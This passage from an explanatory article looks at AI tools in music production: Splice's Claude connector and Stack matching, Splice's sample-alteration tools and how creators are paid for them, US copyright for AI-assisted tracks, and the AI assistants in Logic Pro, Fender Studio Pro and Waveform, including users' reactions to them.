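Splice's connector for Claude can build Stacks as well as search for single sounds. Its five tools are `describe_a_sound`, `create_stack`, `download_asset`, `prompt_to_stack` and `share_stack`. Anthropic says `describe_a_sound` is still in beta, and describes Splice's "Create tool", presumably `create_stack`, as a way to build sets of complementary sounds. Anthropic's directory does not list each tool's inputs or outputs, so parts of the following example are guesses based on the tools' names.

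Suppose the user types, "Find a dusty electric piano loop and build a slow house idea around it." Claude can first search for the piano with `describe_a_sound`, which requires Splice's server to compare words with audio. One common method, used by CLAP, trains a model to place recordings and text descriptions in a shared space, with matching pairs close together. The *AutoMashup* results suggest that such a space is a poor guide to whether two sounds fit together, which would be a good reason to search for the accompaniment with a different tool.

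If the resulting list of candidates contains only titles and tags, Claude can't tell which piano sounds dustiest, so the user should listen to a few before choosing. Claude can pass the chosen loop to `create_stack`, and Splice's matching system fills the other layers. Claude might turn "slow" into a tempo setting, if the tool has one. `share_stack` would then produce a link for hearing the result, and `download_asset` would fetch the loops, which Splice licenses only to subscribers.

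The remaining tool, `prompt_to_stack`, seems to turn a description directly into a Stack. It would suit a request like "give me a slow, dusty house idea", where the user has no particular loop in mind. Someone who cares which piano is used would do better with the longer route, since `prompt_to_stack` may select one automatically.

*TOMI* (2025) describes a research system in which the language model GPT-4o plans a complete electronic track, and software searches a collection for samples with the attributes each part needs. When several samples match, the system picks one at random. Splice's compatibility search ought to choose better than that. But TOMI also plans how a song develops, whereas a Stack is a group of loops that repeat together, which the Claude user still has to turn into a song.

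### Do matched tracks sound alike?

Splice tells customers that the chance of anyone else hearing the same Stack is "incredibly low", because 1.4 million loops allow billions of combinations. The actual number is far higher, at about $3.7\times10^{44}$ ways to choose eight loops from 1.4 million, but the system is designed to avoid nearly all of them.

Suppose two users start with the same piano loop and each adds drums, bass and a pad, choosing each layer from Splice's top 20 suggestions. If the lists stay fixed, there are only 8,000 possible Stacks. The numbers are invented, and Splice's lists change as users add layers, which would increase the variety. But two songs with different Stacks can still sound alike if they share a recognisable melody.

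In February 2020, before Splice had any compatibility matching, the singer Asher Monroe pointed out that Justin Bieber's "Running Over" had the same hook as Monroe's 2019 song "Synergy". According to a Verge report excerpted by REDEF, neither had copied the other, and the melody came from a Splice sample by the producer Laxcity. Splice licenses the same loop to many customers, so a popular loop can appear in many songs.

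The producer Afrojack had a different complaint about Fred again..'s 2023 track "Ten", which he described as four Splice loops "on top of each other". MusicRadar could identify only two, and noted that Fred again.. had sped up one of them. Afrojack was mainly disappointed that Fred again.. had made so little of the music from scratch, a complaint that can apply even to a track that doesn't sound like any other.

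There is better evidence that automatic matching can narrow people's choices. When Rockman ranked samples directly with the interval table, only 64 of the 631 appeared in any top-ten list. A single quiet drone appeared in 97 per cent of the lists, because a bland, sustained note clashes with very little. If Splice had built its system this way, many Stacks would contain the same few sounds.

Rockman's learned embedding mostly solved the problem. It suggested 625 of the 631 samples at least once, because no point in the space can be close to every other point when the sounds are well spread out. Splice also uses distances, so it may avoid the problem in the same way. However, the 625 samples include any that were suggested only once, so the count doesn't measure how evenly the suggestions were spread. It also comes from a library that two composers had assembled, and Splice's catalogue is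 thousands of times larger.

Splice's download figures show signs of both concentration and variety. Three volumes of one series, Oliver's Power Tools, were among its ten most popular packs in 2024, according to Splice. But hip-hop, the most popular genre, accounted for only about 14 per cent of the year's nearly 350 million downloads, based on figures in Music Business Worldwide's *Splice, which hit nearly 350m downloads in 2024, reveals the fastest-growing genres*. Splice's *Core Trends 2026* argues that music is splitting into ever smaller genres. It also says that more than half of 2025's leading packs had come out within the past year, and takes this as a sign that producers follow current trends.

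None of this settles the question, because a genre can grow while everyone in it uses the same few loops. A better measure would be how evenly downloads are spread across loops, compared between people who use compatibility matching and people who search by hand. Splice should have the data to calculate this.

Popular songs also sound alike for reasons older than AI. The Pudding (2018) found that ten producers were behind about 40 per cent of the top-five hits in the United States from 2010 to 2014, up from 19 per cent in the late 1980s. Weekly SA Mirror reports that a study compared hip-hop from 2002 with Spotify's RapCaviar playlist and found that 43 of the 50 current songs used one of two nearly identical drum patterns. HipHopCanada, apparently describing the same study, puts much of the blame on streaming playlists, which reward songs that listeners won't skip. The study compared one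 year's hits with one playlist, so it can't isolate the cause, but a producer aiming for that playlist has a reason to choose a familiar beat with or without AI.

Matching probably makes tracks more alike when many people start from the same popular loop and accept the first suggestions. It could make tracks more varied when people would otherwise go straight to the best-selling pack. Koretzky hoped CoSo would surface a more diverse selection of sounds, but also accepted that "something that sounds good might not necessarily be interesting". The most reliable way to get a distinctive Stack is to start from one's own loop, since no other customer can download it.

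## Altered samples: who is paid and who owns the track

In April 2026, Splice announced three tools that use AI to change loops from its catalogue, called Variations, Craft and Magic Fit (Music Business Worldwide, *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators*, 2026). They give the many producers who can't record a loop good enough to build a song around another way to avoid sounding like everyone else. When software changes a loop, it is less clear what the musician who recorded the original should earn and who owns a song made from the new version.

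### Three ways to alter a sample

To use Variations in the Sounds plug-in, the user spends a credit to license a sample, clicks "Create Variations", and gets five new versions, which match the project's key and tempo by default. Splice's guide also describes "pitch weights", which let the user favour particular notes, and a setting for how closely the result follows them.

Ordinary pitch-shifting moves every note in a loop by the same amount, so the tune keeps its shape, but Variations can change the tune. Suppose a guitar loop in A minor keeps landing on B while the song holds an F major chord, which sounds tense because B and F are a tritone apart. The user could give more weight to A, C and F, and one of the new versions might then avoid the B.

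Splice has not specified which parts of a sound Variations preserves. Music Business Worldwide refers to the sound's "core characteristics", and MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators* refers to its identity. Both terms probably mean the instrument and its tone, and perhaps the general feel of the phrase. A version that stays close to a popular loop may keep the hook that makes the loop recognisable, although Splice advertised Variations as a way to "move beyond popular, recognizable sounds".

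With Craft, the user picks a loop they have already licensed. An AI model analyses the loop's frequencies and builds a playable preset with the original sound and 12 altered ones. Keys at the low end of the keyboard switch between them. In a video that Splice released in July, the producer Devon Johnson makes a preset from a flute loop. The altered sounds can differ drastically from one another, so the user may have to try several to find one that still resembles a flute.

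Splice's marketing article *The future of music creation, built the right way* promotes Craft for use on a "one-shot", a recording of a single hit or note. But according to Splice's instructions, one-shots don't appear in the list of samples that Craft can use.

Splice designed Magic Fit to adapt any of its sounds to the harmony and rhythm of the user's session. It would presumably follow the song's chord changes, so the user wouldn't have to set pitch weights by hand. Splice scheduled it for summer 2026 but seems to have missed that date. It still described features called Blend and Fit as coming soon in its notes on a Sounds plug-in update at the end of July and in its guide to Variations in late November. Fit is probably Magic Fit under a shorter name.

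Help pages often go out of date, but other evidence also suggests a delay. Splice updated its plug-in FAQ to cover a newer feature, Drum Pads, but added nothing about Fit. Synthtopia's feature list for Splice Create doesn't mention Magic Fit either.

### Counting the payments

Splice pays the creator of a sample when a user licenses it, and again when the user downloads an altered version. For a single session, that gives

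$$\text{payments} = \text{samples newly licensed} + \text{variations downloaded}$$

Once a user has licensed a sample, its creator seems to earn nothing from further versions until the user keeps one. Splice's post about the plug-in ties the first payment to the credit that adds the sample to the user's library, and under Splice's *Terms of Use* (2014, last updated September 2025), users can download a licensed sample again without spending another credit. However, the announcement promised payment each time a sound is used "as a source", which could mean a payment for every click on "Create Variations".

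Suppose a producer listens to 40 loops and licenses three, each by a different musician. The producer also goes back to a vocal loop licensed last year.

| Sample | Newly licensed | Variations made | Variations downloaded | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric piano | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Bass | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Drums | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vocal from last year | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 20 | 4 | 7 |

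The session uses seven credits and produces seven payments, three of them to the pianist. Nobody is paid for the 16 variations that the producer rejects.

Splice's announcement and help pages don't give the amount of a payment. At $12.99 for 100 credits, a subscriber pays about 13 cents per credit, or 91 cents for this session, and Splice presumably keeps part of that. Splice probably receives more than 13 cents per download, because many subscribers leave credits unspent. Dividing its reported revenue of more than $100 million a year by the nearly 350 million downloads in 2024 gives about 29 cents, including money from other products. Splice also has to cover its costs from that, so the pianist probably earns less than a dollar from the three payments. Some samples come from labels, which may also take a share.

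Payments also can't depend entirely on credits. Splice sells plans that let subscribers license up to 100 new sounds a day inside Ableton Live, Studio One or Pro Tools, with no monthly credit allowance. A subscriber who reached that limit every day would license about 3,000 sounds a month. Splice could hardly pay as much for each of those sounds as for a download on a 100-credit plan, unless it expects very few people to come near the limit.

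Wieduwilt (2026), in *Splice launches 3 GenAI tools (Variations, Craft, Magic Fit)*, warned that creators could get more downloads without earning more. This would happen if Splice divides a fixed pool of money among them. For example, if the pool is $1,000 and a drummer has 100 of 10,000 downloads, the drummer receives $10. If variations raise the total to 15,000 and the drummer's downloads to 120, the drummer receives $8. With a fixed payment per download, the drummer would earn a fifth more than before. According to Splice's FAQ, each credit spent on a variation "contributes toward" the creator's payment, which could describe either system.

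Variations could also change which creators get paid, because most subscribers have a limited number of credits. The producer in the example spent three credits on one pianist's work. Without Variations, two of those credits might have gone to other musicians. This shift would favour creators who already have popular loops, though it matters less if subscribers spend credits they would otherwise have left unused.

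How Craft pays creators is less clear. In the subtitle of its press release, Splice (2026) promised that creators would be paid for the outputs of both Variations and Craft. But its instructions for Craft don't mention a credit for each preset, or any payment beyond the one for licensing the loop. The flautist may therefore earn the same from a customer who uses the loop once as from one who turns it into an instrument and plays it in 50 songs. Splice's ordinary licence works that way too, since it lets a customer reuse a loop in any number of songs.

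### When Rheo chooses the sound

Synthtopia does not report whether creators earn anything when Rheo places their sounds in a project, or what happens if the user has no paid plan. Splice's rules for Create mode, the older tool that builds Stacks, are the best available guide, and they mostly delay payment until export. Users can hear the loops in a Stack without spending credits. To export it, they need a paid plan and have to buy every sample they don't already have, according to Splice's help page.

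If Splice Create follows this pattern, Rheo could try 20 basslines and only the musician who made the one the user exports would be paid. Musicians would earn less than if they were paid for each placement, but users would have no reason to stop Rheo from trying unfamiliar sounds.

A free user might then never generate a payment. Splice tells people who use Create mode for free that they don't own their Stacks and may use them only for promotional, non-commercial purposes. The terms for free users of the new DAW may be different.

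Rheo's choices could also affect who gets paid. If Rheo answers a request for a bassline with a recorded loop, Splice has a creator to pay. If it generates MIDI instead, the payment rule for Variations would not apply, because the notes don't start from any one creator's sample. A user who only asked for "a bassline that fits" may not notice which they got. Splice could favour loops when both would work, or at least show users when Rheo has used a musician's recording.

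### Payment without clear consent

Splice argues its approach differs from most music AI because every tool begins with a sound that a person made and Splice licensed. A producer who alters that sound still decides what to do with it, and its creator earns money from the new version. Wieduwilt contrasts this with Suno and Udio, whose music generators have drawn lawsuits over their training data. Two people who supply sounds to Splice praised the tools in its announcement. Ms Mavy, founder of the sample label Afroplug, welcomed "more ways for us to earn", and the sample creator Oliver said Splice had built the technology with creators. Oliver's packs are among the most popular on Splice, so Oliver may gain more from Variations than most creators.

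Kakul Srivastava, Splice's chief executive, told MusicRadar in 2024 that Splice would not use generative AI to "'generate' a library of samples". Variations comes close to doing this because it generates new audio. But each variation starts from a human recording and goes into the user's own library. Splice has not said that it will sell variations to other customers.

Wieduwilt's main objection is about consent. The launch materials didn't address whether creators had agreed to let AI alter their work, and as of 15 April, Splice had announced no way to opt out. Wieduwilt thinks the terms creators accepted when they supplied their sounds probably allow such changes. If so, a musician who signed up years ago may have given permission without having anything like Variations in mind. If a label supplied the sample, the label may have agreed on the musician's behalf.

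Splice says in its 2025 statement, *Responsible AI Principles*, that it talks to creators before releasing a tool and lets some of them test it early through a programme called Soundcheck. This can improve a tool, but it isn't the same as asking each creator for permission. In its FAQ for the Sounds plug-in, Splice says that creators get paid for variations and that the tool doesn't replace human-made samples, but it doesn't say whether a creator can refuse.

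Wieduwilt also cites Jack Conte, chief executive of the fan-funding site Patreon, who wants AI companies to obtain consent and give credit and compensation. Splice provides compensation, but its licence doesn't require customers to name the musician behind a sample. According to Splice's licensing FAQ, they may not do so without that person's express permission. This protects a singer from appearing to endorse a song they have never heard, but a musician whose loop becomes the centre of a hit may get no public recognition for it.

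Splice trained Variations on "licensed, royalty-free content". When the model alters a guitar loop, the payment rule covers only the loop's creator, not the musicians behind the many other recordings the model learned from. Splice's principles promise payment when sounds "contribute to AI-powered features", which could include training. Splice has not said whether it already makes such payments or how it would calculate them.

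This gap will matter more if Splice moves towards tools that don't start from a particular sample. In May 2026 it agreed to add music models from ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices. RightsTech's *Splice Inks 'Responsible AI' Deal with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports Srivastava's promise that the resulting products would compensate the original sample creators "with every use". That is easy to do when the user starts with a loop, but if the user types "sad piano" and the model generates the music from scratch, Splice would need another way to decide which creators to pay.

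Splice also partnered with Universal Music Group in December 2025. According to Wieduwilt, Srivastava said the partnership would involve training on Universal's catalogue "the right way". Universal's artists would then face the same question of whether a licence from their record company counts as their own consent.

### Why two people can release the same loop

Under Splice's terms, customers get a non-exclusive licence, so Splice can give the same rights to everyone else. If two singers each write a song over the same guitar loop, both can release their songs, and neither infringes the other's rights merely by using the loop. Each owns what they added, such as the words and the vocal, but neither owns the guitar part.

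The licence also prohibits customers from reselling a sample in a new sample pack, even after changing it, and from using Splice's samples as "source or training material" for AI models. Variations and Craft do use samples as source material, but Splice makes those tools. A customer who uploads a Splice loop to another company's AI generator and asks for a new version is probably breaking the agreement.

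Splice states that a variation has the same licence as the original sample. Splice markets the result as "something unique to you", but this describes the sound, and the user doesn't get exclusive rights to the variation. Someone else can still license the original and make their own variations, one of which could be very similar.

The licence terms may affect music that Rheo assembles, because they define a new recording as one that combines Splice sounds with "other sounds" and exclude a Stack on its own. Someone who exports eight matching loops from Create mode and releases them unchanged may therefore be outside the licence. Adding a vocal would probably fix this. The terms predate Splice Create, so it is unclear whether a full arrangement made only of catalogue loops counts as a Stack or as a new recording.

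Automated copyright systems have no access to these agreements. Platforms such as YouTube compare uploaded audio with a database of recordings that rights holders supply. If the first singer's distributor adds that song to the database and the second singer uploads a song with the same eight bars of guitar, the system may detect a match and claim the advertising money for the first singer, who has no exclusive right to those bars. A good system would exclude recordings with shared samples, but it relies on people to disclose them.

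To help with such disputes, Splice lets customers generate a "certified license", a PDF that covers up to 25 samples and includes the customer's legal name and artist name. Splice promises only that the license will help the customer challenge a claim, not that it will prevent one. Some distributors and platforms also require exclusive rights to everything in a track before its owner can earn money in certain ways, and a song with a Splice sample can't meet that requirement.

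Variations might reduce false matches, because a new performance of different notes has a different audio fingerprint, but a variation close to the original could still trigger one. The customer would then have to rely on the licence for the original sample, which Splice says automatically covers its variations. A person reviewing the dispute might reasonably ask why the licensed loop sounds slightly different from the one in the song.

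A licence also depends on Splice having the right to grant it. Splice requires its suppliers to provide original sounds, but someone could still submit a melody copied from a record. If Splice finds out, it may remove the sample, and it says it may try to warn everyone who bought it. By then, some of those customers may have released songs with the sample or made variations that keep the copied melody.

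### Two tracks under US copyright law

Splice tells customers that they own the recordings they make with its sounds. This means Splice won't claim the song, but Splice can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. In the United States, copyright protects only what a person has created, and it's harder to establish what that is when an AI assistant does some of the work.

The US Copyright Office said in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, published in January 2025, that a person who uses AI as a tool keeps the copyright in whatever they created themselves. They can also protect a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or creative changes they make to it. But the Office concluded that prompts alone did not give people enough control over the systems then available. A prompt supplies an idea, and the system determines how that idea is expressed.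 In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't change this, because the user is still choosing from results the system determined.

Courts have so far upheld the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose only listed author was a machine, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The appeals court's ruling doesn't establish how much a person must contribute to qualify as the author. The artist Jason Allen has raised that question in a separate lawsuit, after the Office refused to register an image he made with at least 624 prompts and some later editing.

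Suppose first that a user arranges a song. She writes the words and melody, sings them, cuts up an electric piano loop from Splice, writes a bassline in MIDI, and asks Rheo to group the drums and add reverb. US law treats the composition and the recording as separate works, and she has a strong claim to copyright in both. The composition includes her words, melody and bassline. The recording includes her vocal performance and the way she edited and combined the sounds. Rheo carried out technical steps she requested, so its help shouldn't weaken either claim.

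She still doesn't own the piano loop. If she registers the song, she has to leave the loop out of her claim, along with any AI-generated part that is more than trivial. If she replaces the piano with a variation, her claim would cover how she used the variation in her arrangement. The Office accepts that human work can remain protected when it is still perceptible in an AI system's output, but the human work in the variation belongs to the pianist or to whoever bought the pianist's rights.

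Suppose another user opens an empty project and asks Rheo for a two-minute house track. Rheo may not accept such a request, but assume it picks drum and vocal loops, generates a bassline and chords, and arranges everything, and the user exports the result unchanged. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, this user has probably created nothing that copyright protects, because the request describes a kind of music and Rheo chose the notes, the loops and their order.

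The track still isn't free for anyone to copy, because the drum and vocal loops are human recordings and their owners keep whatever rights they had. A stranger who sold copies of the whole track could be infringing those rights, but the user who requested the track would have little basis to sue. If the stranger took only the generated bassline and played it on another synthesizer, probably nobody could stop them. The same would be true of a very common chord progression, even if a person had written it.

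This user could still have permission to release the track, because the generated bassline might count as one of the "other sounds" that Splice's licence requires, even though the user has no copyright in it. Distributors may also accept the track. The user would have a problem later if they tried to stop someone from copying it or sold what they believed were exclusive rights.

Most music from Splice Create will probably fall between these examples. A user might start with Rheo's house track, replace half the loops, move the vocal and write a new melody. The melody would be theirs, and the new arrangement might be too. In January 2025, the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey built by selecting and combining many AI-generated pieces. The registration covers Keirsey's selection and arrangement, not the pieces. A producer who assembles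 generated parts with similar care could argue for the same protection.

Authorship also depends partly on how detailed a spoken request is. "Make the bass darker" leaves the important choices to Rheo, while "Play A for two beats, then C, then E" specifies the notes, much as a composer might dictate them to an assistant. If the sequence is original enough, the person who dictated it has a good case for being its author.

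An exported audio file doesn't show who made these choices. A user who expects to sell or register a song should keep earlier versions of the project and a record of what they asked Rheo to do, especially if they rewrote parts it generated.

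## AI assistants in Logic Pro, Fender Studio Pro and Waveform

Apple released Logic Pro 13 on 5 November 2026, two days before Synthtopia reported Splice Create's launch. Logic Pro 13 also has an AI assistant that takes typed and spoken commands. Fender Studio Pro and Tracktion's DAW, Waveform, gained assistants in 2026 too. Ableton put Live 13 into public beta on 10 November without mentioning AI.

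Splice could plan its DAW and its assistant together, while Apple, Fender and Tracktion had to add assistants to programs that people had used for years. Some of those users didn't want an assistant.

### Fender's assistant answers from the manual

The Studio Assistant in Fender Studio Pro 8.1 is a chat panel that opens beside the program's browser and answers questions using Fender's documentation and other online material. Assistants of this kind usually search the manual before they reply. The software splits the manual into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to the question, often with embeddings like those that compare sounds. It then gives those passages to a language model along with the question. If they include the relevant part of the manual, the model is less likely to invent a menu.

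The reviewer in Sound On Sound's review *Fender Studio Pro 8.1* has written tutorials on the program for years and still keeps the manual close at hand. The manual is thorough, but its search works badly and it takes up much of the screen. The AI assistant solved both problems by giving detailed answers to specific questions in a floating window, which the reviewer could keep open while following the instructions. It also explained general techniques, such as what compression is for. It handled vague questions less well, answering the reviewer's opening question, "How does this work?", with a curt remark about the word "this".

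The assistant did much worse when the answer depended on the song. When asked how to improve a mix, it gave general tips on EQ, compression and reverb, and the reviewer saw no "meaningful connection" to the open project. It also kept reporting that the selected track's volume was at negative infinity (silent) and recommended turning up a track that was already audible.

That particular mistake has a plausible technical cause. Software converts a gain $g$, the number that multiplies a sound's level, into decibels with

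$$20\log_{10}(g)$$

A gain of 1 leaves the sound unchanged and equals 0 dB, while a gain of 0 silences it and equals negative infinity dB. The assistant would have received the wrong value of negative infinity if Fender's software had failed to read the volume and substituted a zero, or had mistaken a fader at 0 dB for a gain of 0. The language model may also have made the figure up. In any of these cases, a beginner might follow the advice and make a loud track louder.

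The assistant is still in beta, and Sound On Sound's reviewer found that it occasionally produced "garbled nonsense". Only Studio Pro+ subscribers can use it, which the reviewer thought bizarre for a feature that would help every user. It probably runs on remote servers, since it consults online material, but the reviewer doesn't say.

Fender keeps its tools for generating and altering audio in a separate panel, which the music company Moises supplies. The panel can split a recording into up to 20 kinds of instrument, compared with four for Fender's own tool. It can also convert one voice into another and generate a part from a text prompt. Moises has a free tier and two paid tiers, which cost £2.91 and £14.58 a month, paid annually. Users who want both the assistant and the best Moises tools therefore need two subscriptions. They also have to know which panel to use, whereas a Splice Create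 user can ask for advice and for a bassline in the same program.

### Waveform reads notes and measures the mix

Waveform's assistant has access to more of the user's music. According to Tracktion's *Waveform 14 Public Beta*, a forum announcement from April 2026, it can read the MIDI clips in a project and write parts to go with them. For example, a user with a melody could ask for a bassline and drum pattern to suit it. The assistant also uses the manual to answer questions and gives advice on production and composition.

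MIDI works well with language models because a musical part takes up little text. A four-bar melody with 16 notes needs 16 short entries. At 120 beats per minute, those four bars last eight seconds, and a CD-quality stereo recording of them contains 705,600 numbers. If the first bar of the melody uses A, C and E, a model can infer an A minor chord and put an A in the bass. But it can't tell from the notes alone that the synthesizer playing them is too bright.

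The assistant can also write scripts, which are short programs that operate Waveform. Tracktion's example is a script that renames every clip after its track. In a project with 40 tracks of ten clips each, that replaces 400 small edits. The research system DAWZY has a language model write code in a similar way, but Waveform lets the user save the script and run it again later. A saved script does the same thing each time, without the model. An error in the script can affect all 400 clips at once, so it would be sensible to try a new one on a copy of the project.

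Users can tell the assistant to remember their tastes, such as a liking for jungle. They can also create short commands for frequent requests and write "skills", which hold detailed instructions for future tasks.

With version 14.1, the assistant can also measure the mix, including its loudness, true peak and masking. Measurements like these are a practical way to give a language model information about audio, because the program does the calculation and the model only has to interpret a few numbers.

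True peak shows how this works. A digital recording stores the height of a sound wave at regular moments, and playback equipment turns those points into a smooth curve. The curve can rise above every stored point. Suppose a recording has 48,000 points per second and contains a steady tone at 12,000 Hz, so each cycle of the wave has four points. If they fall halfway between the wave's peaks and the places where it crosses zero, each reaches only about 0.71 of the true height. An ordinary peak meter then reads too low by

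$$20\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{0.71}\right)\approx 3\text{ dB}$$

A producer who trusted that meter could raise the track until the stored points reached 0 dB, the highest level most audio files can hold. The curve would then peak 3 dB above that limit, and the playback equipment might distort. A true-peak meter estimates the curve by calculating extra points, commonly three between each stored pair. Here, one of the extra points lands exactly on the peak. The gap is usually smaller in real music, but often large enough to matter on a loud track.

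Producers commonly keep the true peak at or below −1 dB. If a song measures +0.6 dB, the simplest fix is to turn the whole song down by 1.6 dB. Someone who wants to keep it loud might instead use a limiter, which turns down only the loudest moments.

The loudness measurement can help with this choice. Many streaming services turn loud songs down to about −14 LUFS (a unit of average loudness). If the song measures −9 LUFS, such a service would turn it down by 5 dB, so the producer can lower it by 1.6 dB first without changing how loud it sounds to listeners there. An assistant with both numbers could recommend this, but one that can't read the project could only explain the general rule.

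Masking involves more judgement, because measuring it doesn't show which track to change. It happens when one sound makes another hard to hear because both are strong at similar frequencies. Software can estimate it by comparing two tracks in each frequency range, and might find that an electric piano masks the vocal around 300 Hz. The usual advice is to cut the piano by a few decibels there, but if the piano plays the hook, the producer may prefer to cut those frequencies in the vocal instead.

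Waveform starts at $249, according to Sound On Sound's *Tracktion unleash Waveform 14 DAW*, with 40 per cent off for a limited time after its release on 29 June. The assistant has no subscription. Users pay OpenAI or Anthropic for each request, using a key, which is a code that identifies their account with that company. Waveform runs on the user's computer, but the model runs on the AI company's servers, so the text of a request and any notes the model needs must be sent there.

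AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes, a request that sends 8,000 tokens of project data and gets 1,000 back would cost 6.5 cents, so 200 requests would cost $13. Long conversations cost more because the program usually sends the earlier messages again each time. Someone who asks three questions a month would pay almost nothing, and a subscription is unlikely to cost less. But they would first have to set up an account and a key, which is inconvenient for someone who only wants to know why their vocal sounds muddy.

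### Logic Pro carries out commands

Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac release notes* give 26 examples of requests that Logic Pro's assistant accepts, and 24 of them are commands. A user can ask it to rename a track, pan the rhythm guitar halfway to the left, add a compressor to the vocal or move a section to bar 31. It can also add a lo-fi drum loop or a chord progression, and it can direct Logic's Session Players, software musicians that generate their own parts, in response to requests such as "Make the drummer play with more intensity". These abilities cover much of what Synthtopia reports Splice Create can do on command.

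Some of these commands have only one correct result, so a user who asks for a 6/8 time signature can easily see whether the assistant has set it. "Roll off some high end" is less precise, because a cut above 12,000 Hz may be barely noticeable and one above 4,000 Hz can make a track sound dull. "Add a vibey chord progression" leaves nearly every decision to the software.

The precise commands are the easiest to trust, but they often save the least time. Opening the Piano Roll, the window for editing notes, already takes only one key press without the assistant. The assistant is more useful when one request replaces repeated work, such as colouring every drum track red. It may also help people who know what they want but not what Logic calls it. For example, a newcomer could ask it to group some tracks without having heard of a Track Stack.

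To carry out commands like these, the assistant has to identify the vocal track, the selected region and the drums, but none of Apple's examples requires it to judge how the song sounds. It can isolate the drums in a recording using Logic's stem separation tool, without judging the mix. It could also answer the two example questions, about how to use a compressor and how to place a microphone for an acoustic guitar, without looking at the project.

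Early testers disagreed about how useful the assistant is. *A Closer Look at Apple's Upcoming Creator Studio Update* (Voorhees, 2026) called it one of the update's best features. Voorhees had previously set up AI coding tools to search Apple's documentation for Logic, which the program could now do itself. But Voorhees edits podcasts and praised the assistant as a guide to the program, so this is weak evidence about how well it handles a chord progression or a mix.

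Peter Kirn, who runs the music technology site CDM, was more critical. In *Logic Pro 13 gets touch right, but stumbles on "intelligent assistant"*, Kirn (2026) contrasted the assistant with the new touchscreen support. Kirn found that the touch controls worked very well, and said that being able to move a plug-in's window to an iPad, where it resizes to fit the screen, justified the update on its own. Kirn described touch as mature, uncontroversial and something Apple has long done well, and the assistant as "none of those things".

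Kirn also tried searching for sounds by description in Logic's new browser and found the results "hit-or-miss". The browser covers Apple's library, the user's own samples and any Splice sounds they have downloaded. If a search for a "dusty" piano brings up a clean one, the user can hear the mistake and try again. A similar mistake matters more when an assistant chooses the sound and goes straight on to the next step.

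Reports differ on which models Logic's assistant uses. Voorhees reports that it combines models from Apple and OpenAI, as does Patrick (2026) in *Logic Pro’s November Update Adds an AI Assistant and Smarter Music Tools*, but Kirn names Google's Gemini. Both accounts could be true if Apple built its own models on Gemini, but Apple's release notes don't name any model. According to Patrick, Apple had not said as of late October how much of the work happens on the Mac and how much in the cloud. OpenAI's strongest models run on remote servers, so at least some requests probably leave the computer.

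Apple promises never to train models on users' projects or prompts. Logic Pro saves each conversation with its project on the user's Mac, but the conversation does not transfer when the user shares the project or moves it to another computer. Saving the conversation separately would preserve a record of which parts the user asked the assistant to write, which they might want for a copyright claim.

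The assistant requires macOS 27 and works only in English. Musicians who delay system updates to protect their plug-ins can still run Logic 13 without the assistant. The assistant also requires a subscription to Creator Studio, Apple's bundle of creative programs, at $12.99 a month or $129 a year. MacRumors' *Paid $200 for Logic Pro?* (2026) pointed out that people who buy Logic outright for $199.99 don't get the assistant. A monthly subscriber has paid more than that by the sixteenth month, but the subscription also includes programs such as Final Cut Pro, and up to six family members can share it.

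Even subscribers have a monthly limit. *Apple starts offering $50 extended usage packs for AI features* (Holt, 2026) reports that people who reach it must pay to keep using Logic's assistant. The pack costs nearly as much as four months of the subscription. The assistant is therefore a poor choice for constant small commands, which could use up the limit without saving much time.

Apple has been slower to let other companies' assistants into Logic. Voorhees (2026) reported in *Apple Creator Studio to Add MotionVFX, AI Assistants, and MCP Support* that Keynote, Pages and Numbers would let outside AI agents connect through MCP, the standard that Splice's tools for Claude use. Logic was not on that list. Revocalize's assistant for Logic, which works through the program's menus and buttons, is therefore still useful, particularly for people who don't subscribe to Creator Studio.

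### "Let me hide it and disable it"

One person who tried the Waveform 14 beta on Windows quickly uninstalled it. They complained first about the assistant, saying that they would never be interested in AI and that the panel wasted space. They asked Tracktion, "Let me hide it and disable it." They also found the program harder to read and disliked being unable to move a panel to the bottom of the screen, so an option to turn off the assistant might not have changed their mind.

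Another forum user decided to stay on version 13 after reading in the announcement that the assistant was there to help with music-making, "not do it for you". Tracktion presumably meant this to reassure users, but according to the same announcement, the assistant can generate a melody, a bassline and chords for a track. Someone who enjoys writing those parts could fairly see that as doing it for them.

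A third person, replying to that post, called the assistant the best feature "by far, if it works". They would rather have AI write a script than spend a couple of hours on trial and error. Someone else agreed that this would be a big deal, because they were no longer good at writing scripts. Another user wished the developers had worked on something other than AI. These few posts from one forum don't show how common each view is.

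The two sides were partly arguing about different features. The people who praised the assistant mostly wanted help with tasks like renaming clips with a script, which involves no musical decisions, unlike generating a bassline. A DAW could satisfy more people by letting them turn off note generation and keep the scripts and the searchable manual.

Tracktion didn't answer the request for an off switch in that day's discussion. The assistant can't contact a model until the user enters a key, so anyone who never enters one can be fairly confident that it isn't sending their music anywhere. It still takes up space in the panel, though. The forum user who objected to Tracktion's description keeps their music computer offline almost all the time, so an assistant that depends on a remote model would be useless there.

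Sound On Sound's reviewer acknowledged similar objections to Fender's update, writing that whether users want AI in the program is "very much up for debate" and that AI harms the environment. The reviewer then set both issues aside to concentrate on how the tools worked.

The review also quotes Max Gutnik, Fender's chief product officer, on the partnership with Moises: "AI isn't the destination. Making music is." Gutnik argued that technology serves art when it gets out of the way and helps musicians do more. His argument addresses the fear that AI will replace musicians, but not the complaint that the assistant itself gets in the way. Moises addresses a different objection by claiming that it trains its models only on licensed material and that artists get paid. That claim covers the tools in the Moises panel, but the language model behind Fender's Studio Assistant may have different training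 data.

In January, before Logic Pro had an assistant, Apple told MusicRadar that artists don't want AI to replace their creativity but love the idea of help when they need it. People who buy Logic outright don't get the assistant, which happens to suit some objectors. MacRumors presented the restriction as bad news for people who had already paid $200. A free assistant that users could turn off would please both groups, but Apple would then have to pay for requests from customers who had bought the program only once.

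### Ableton leaves AI out of the announcement

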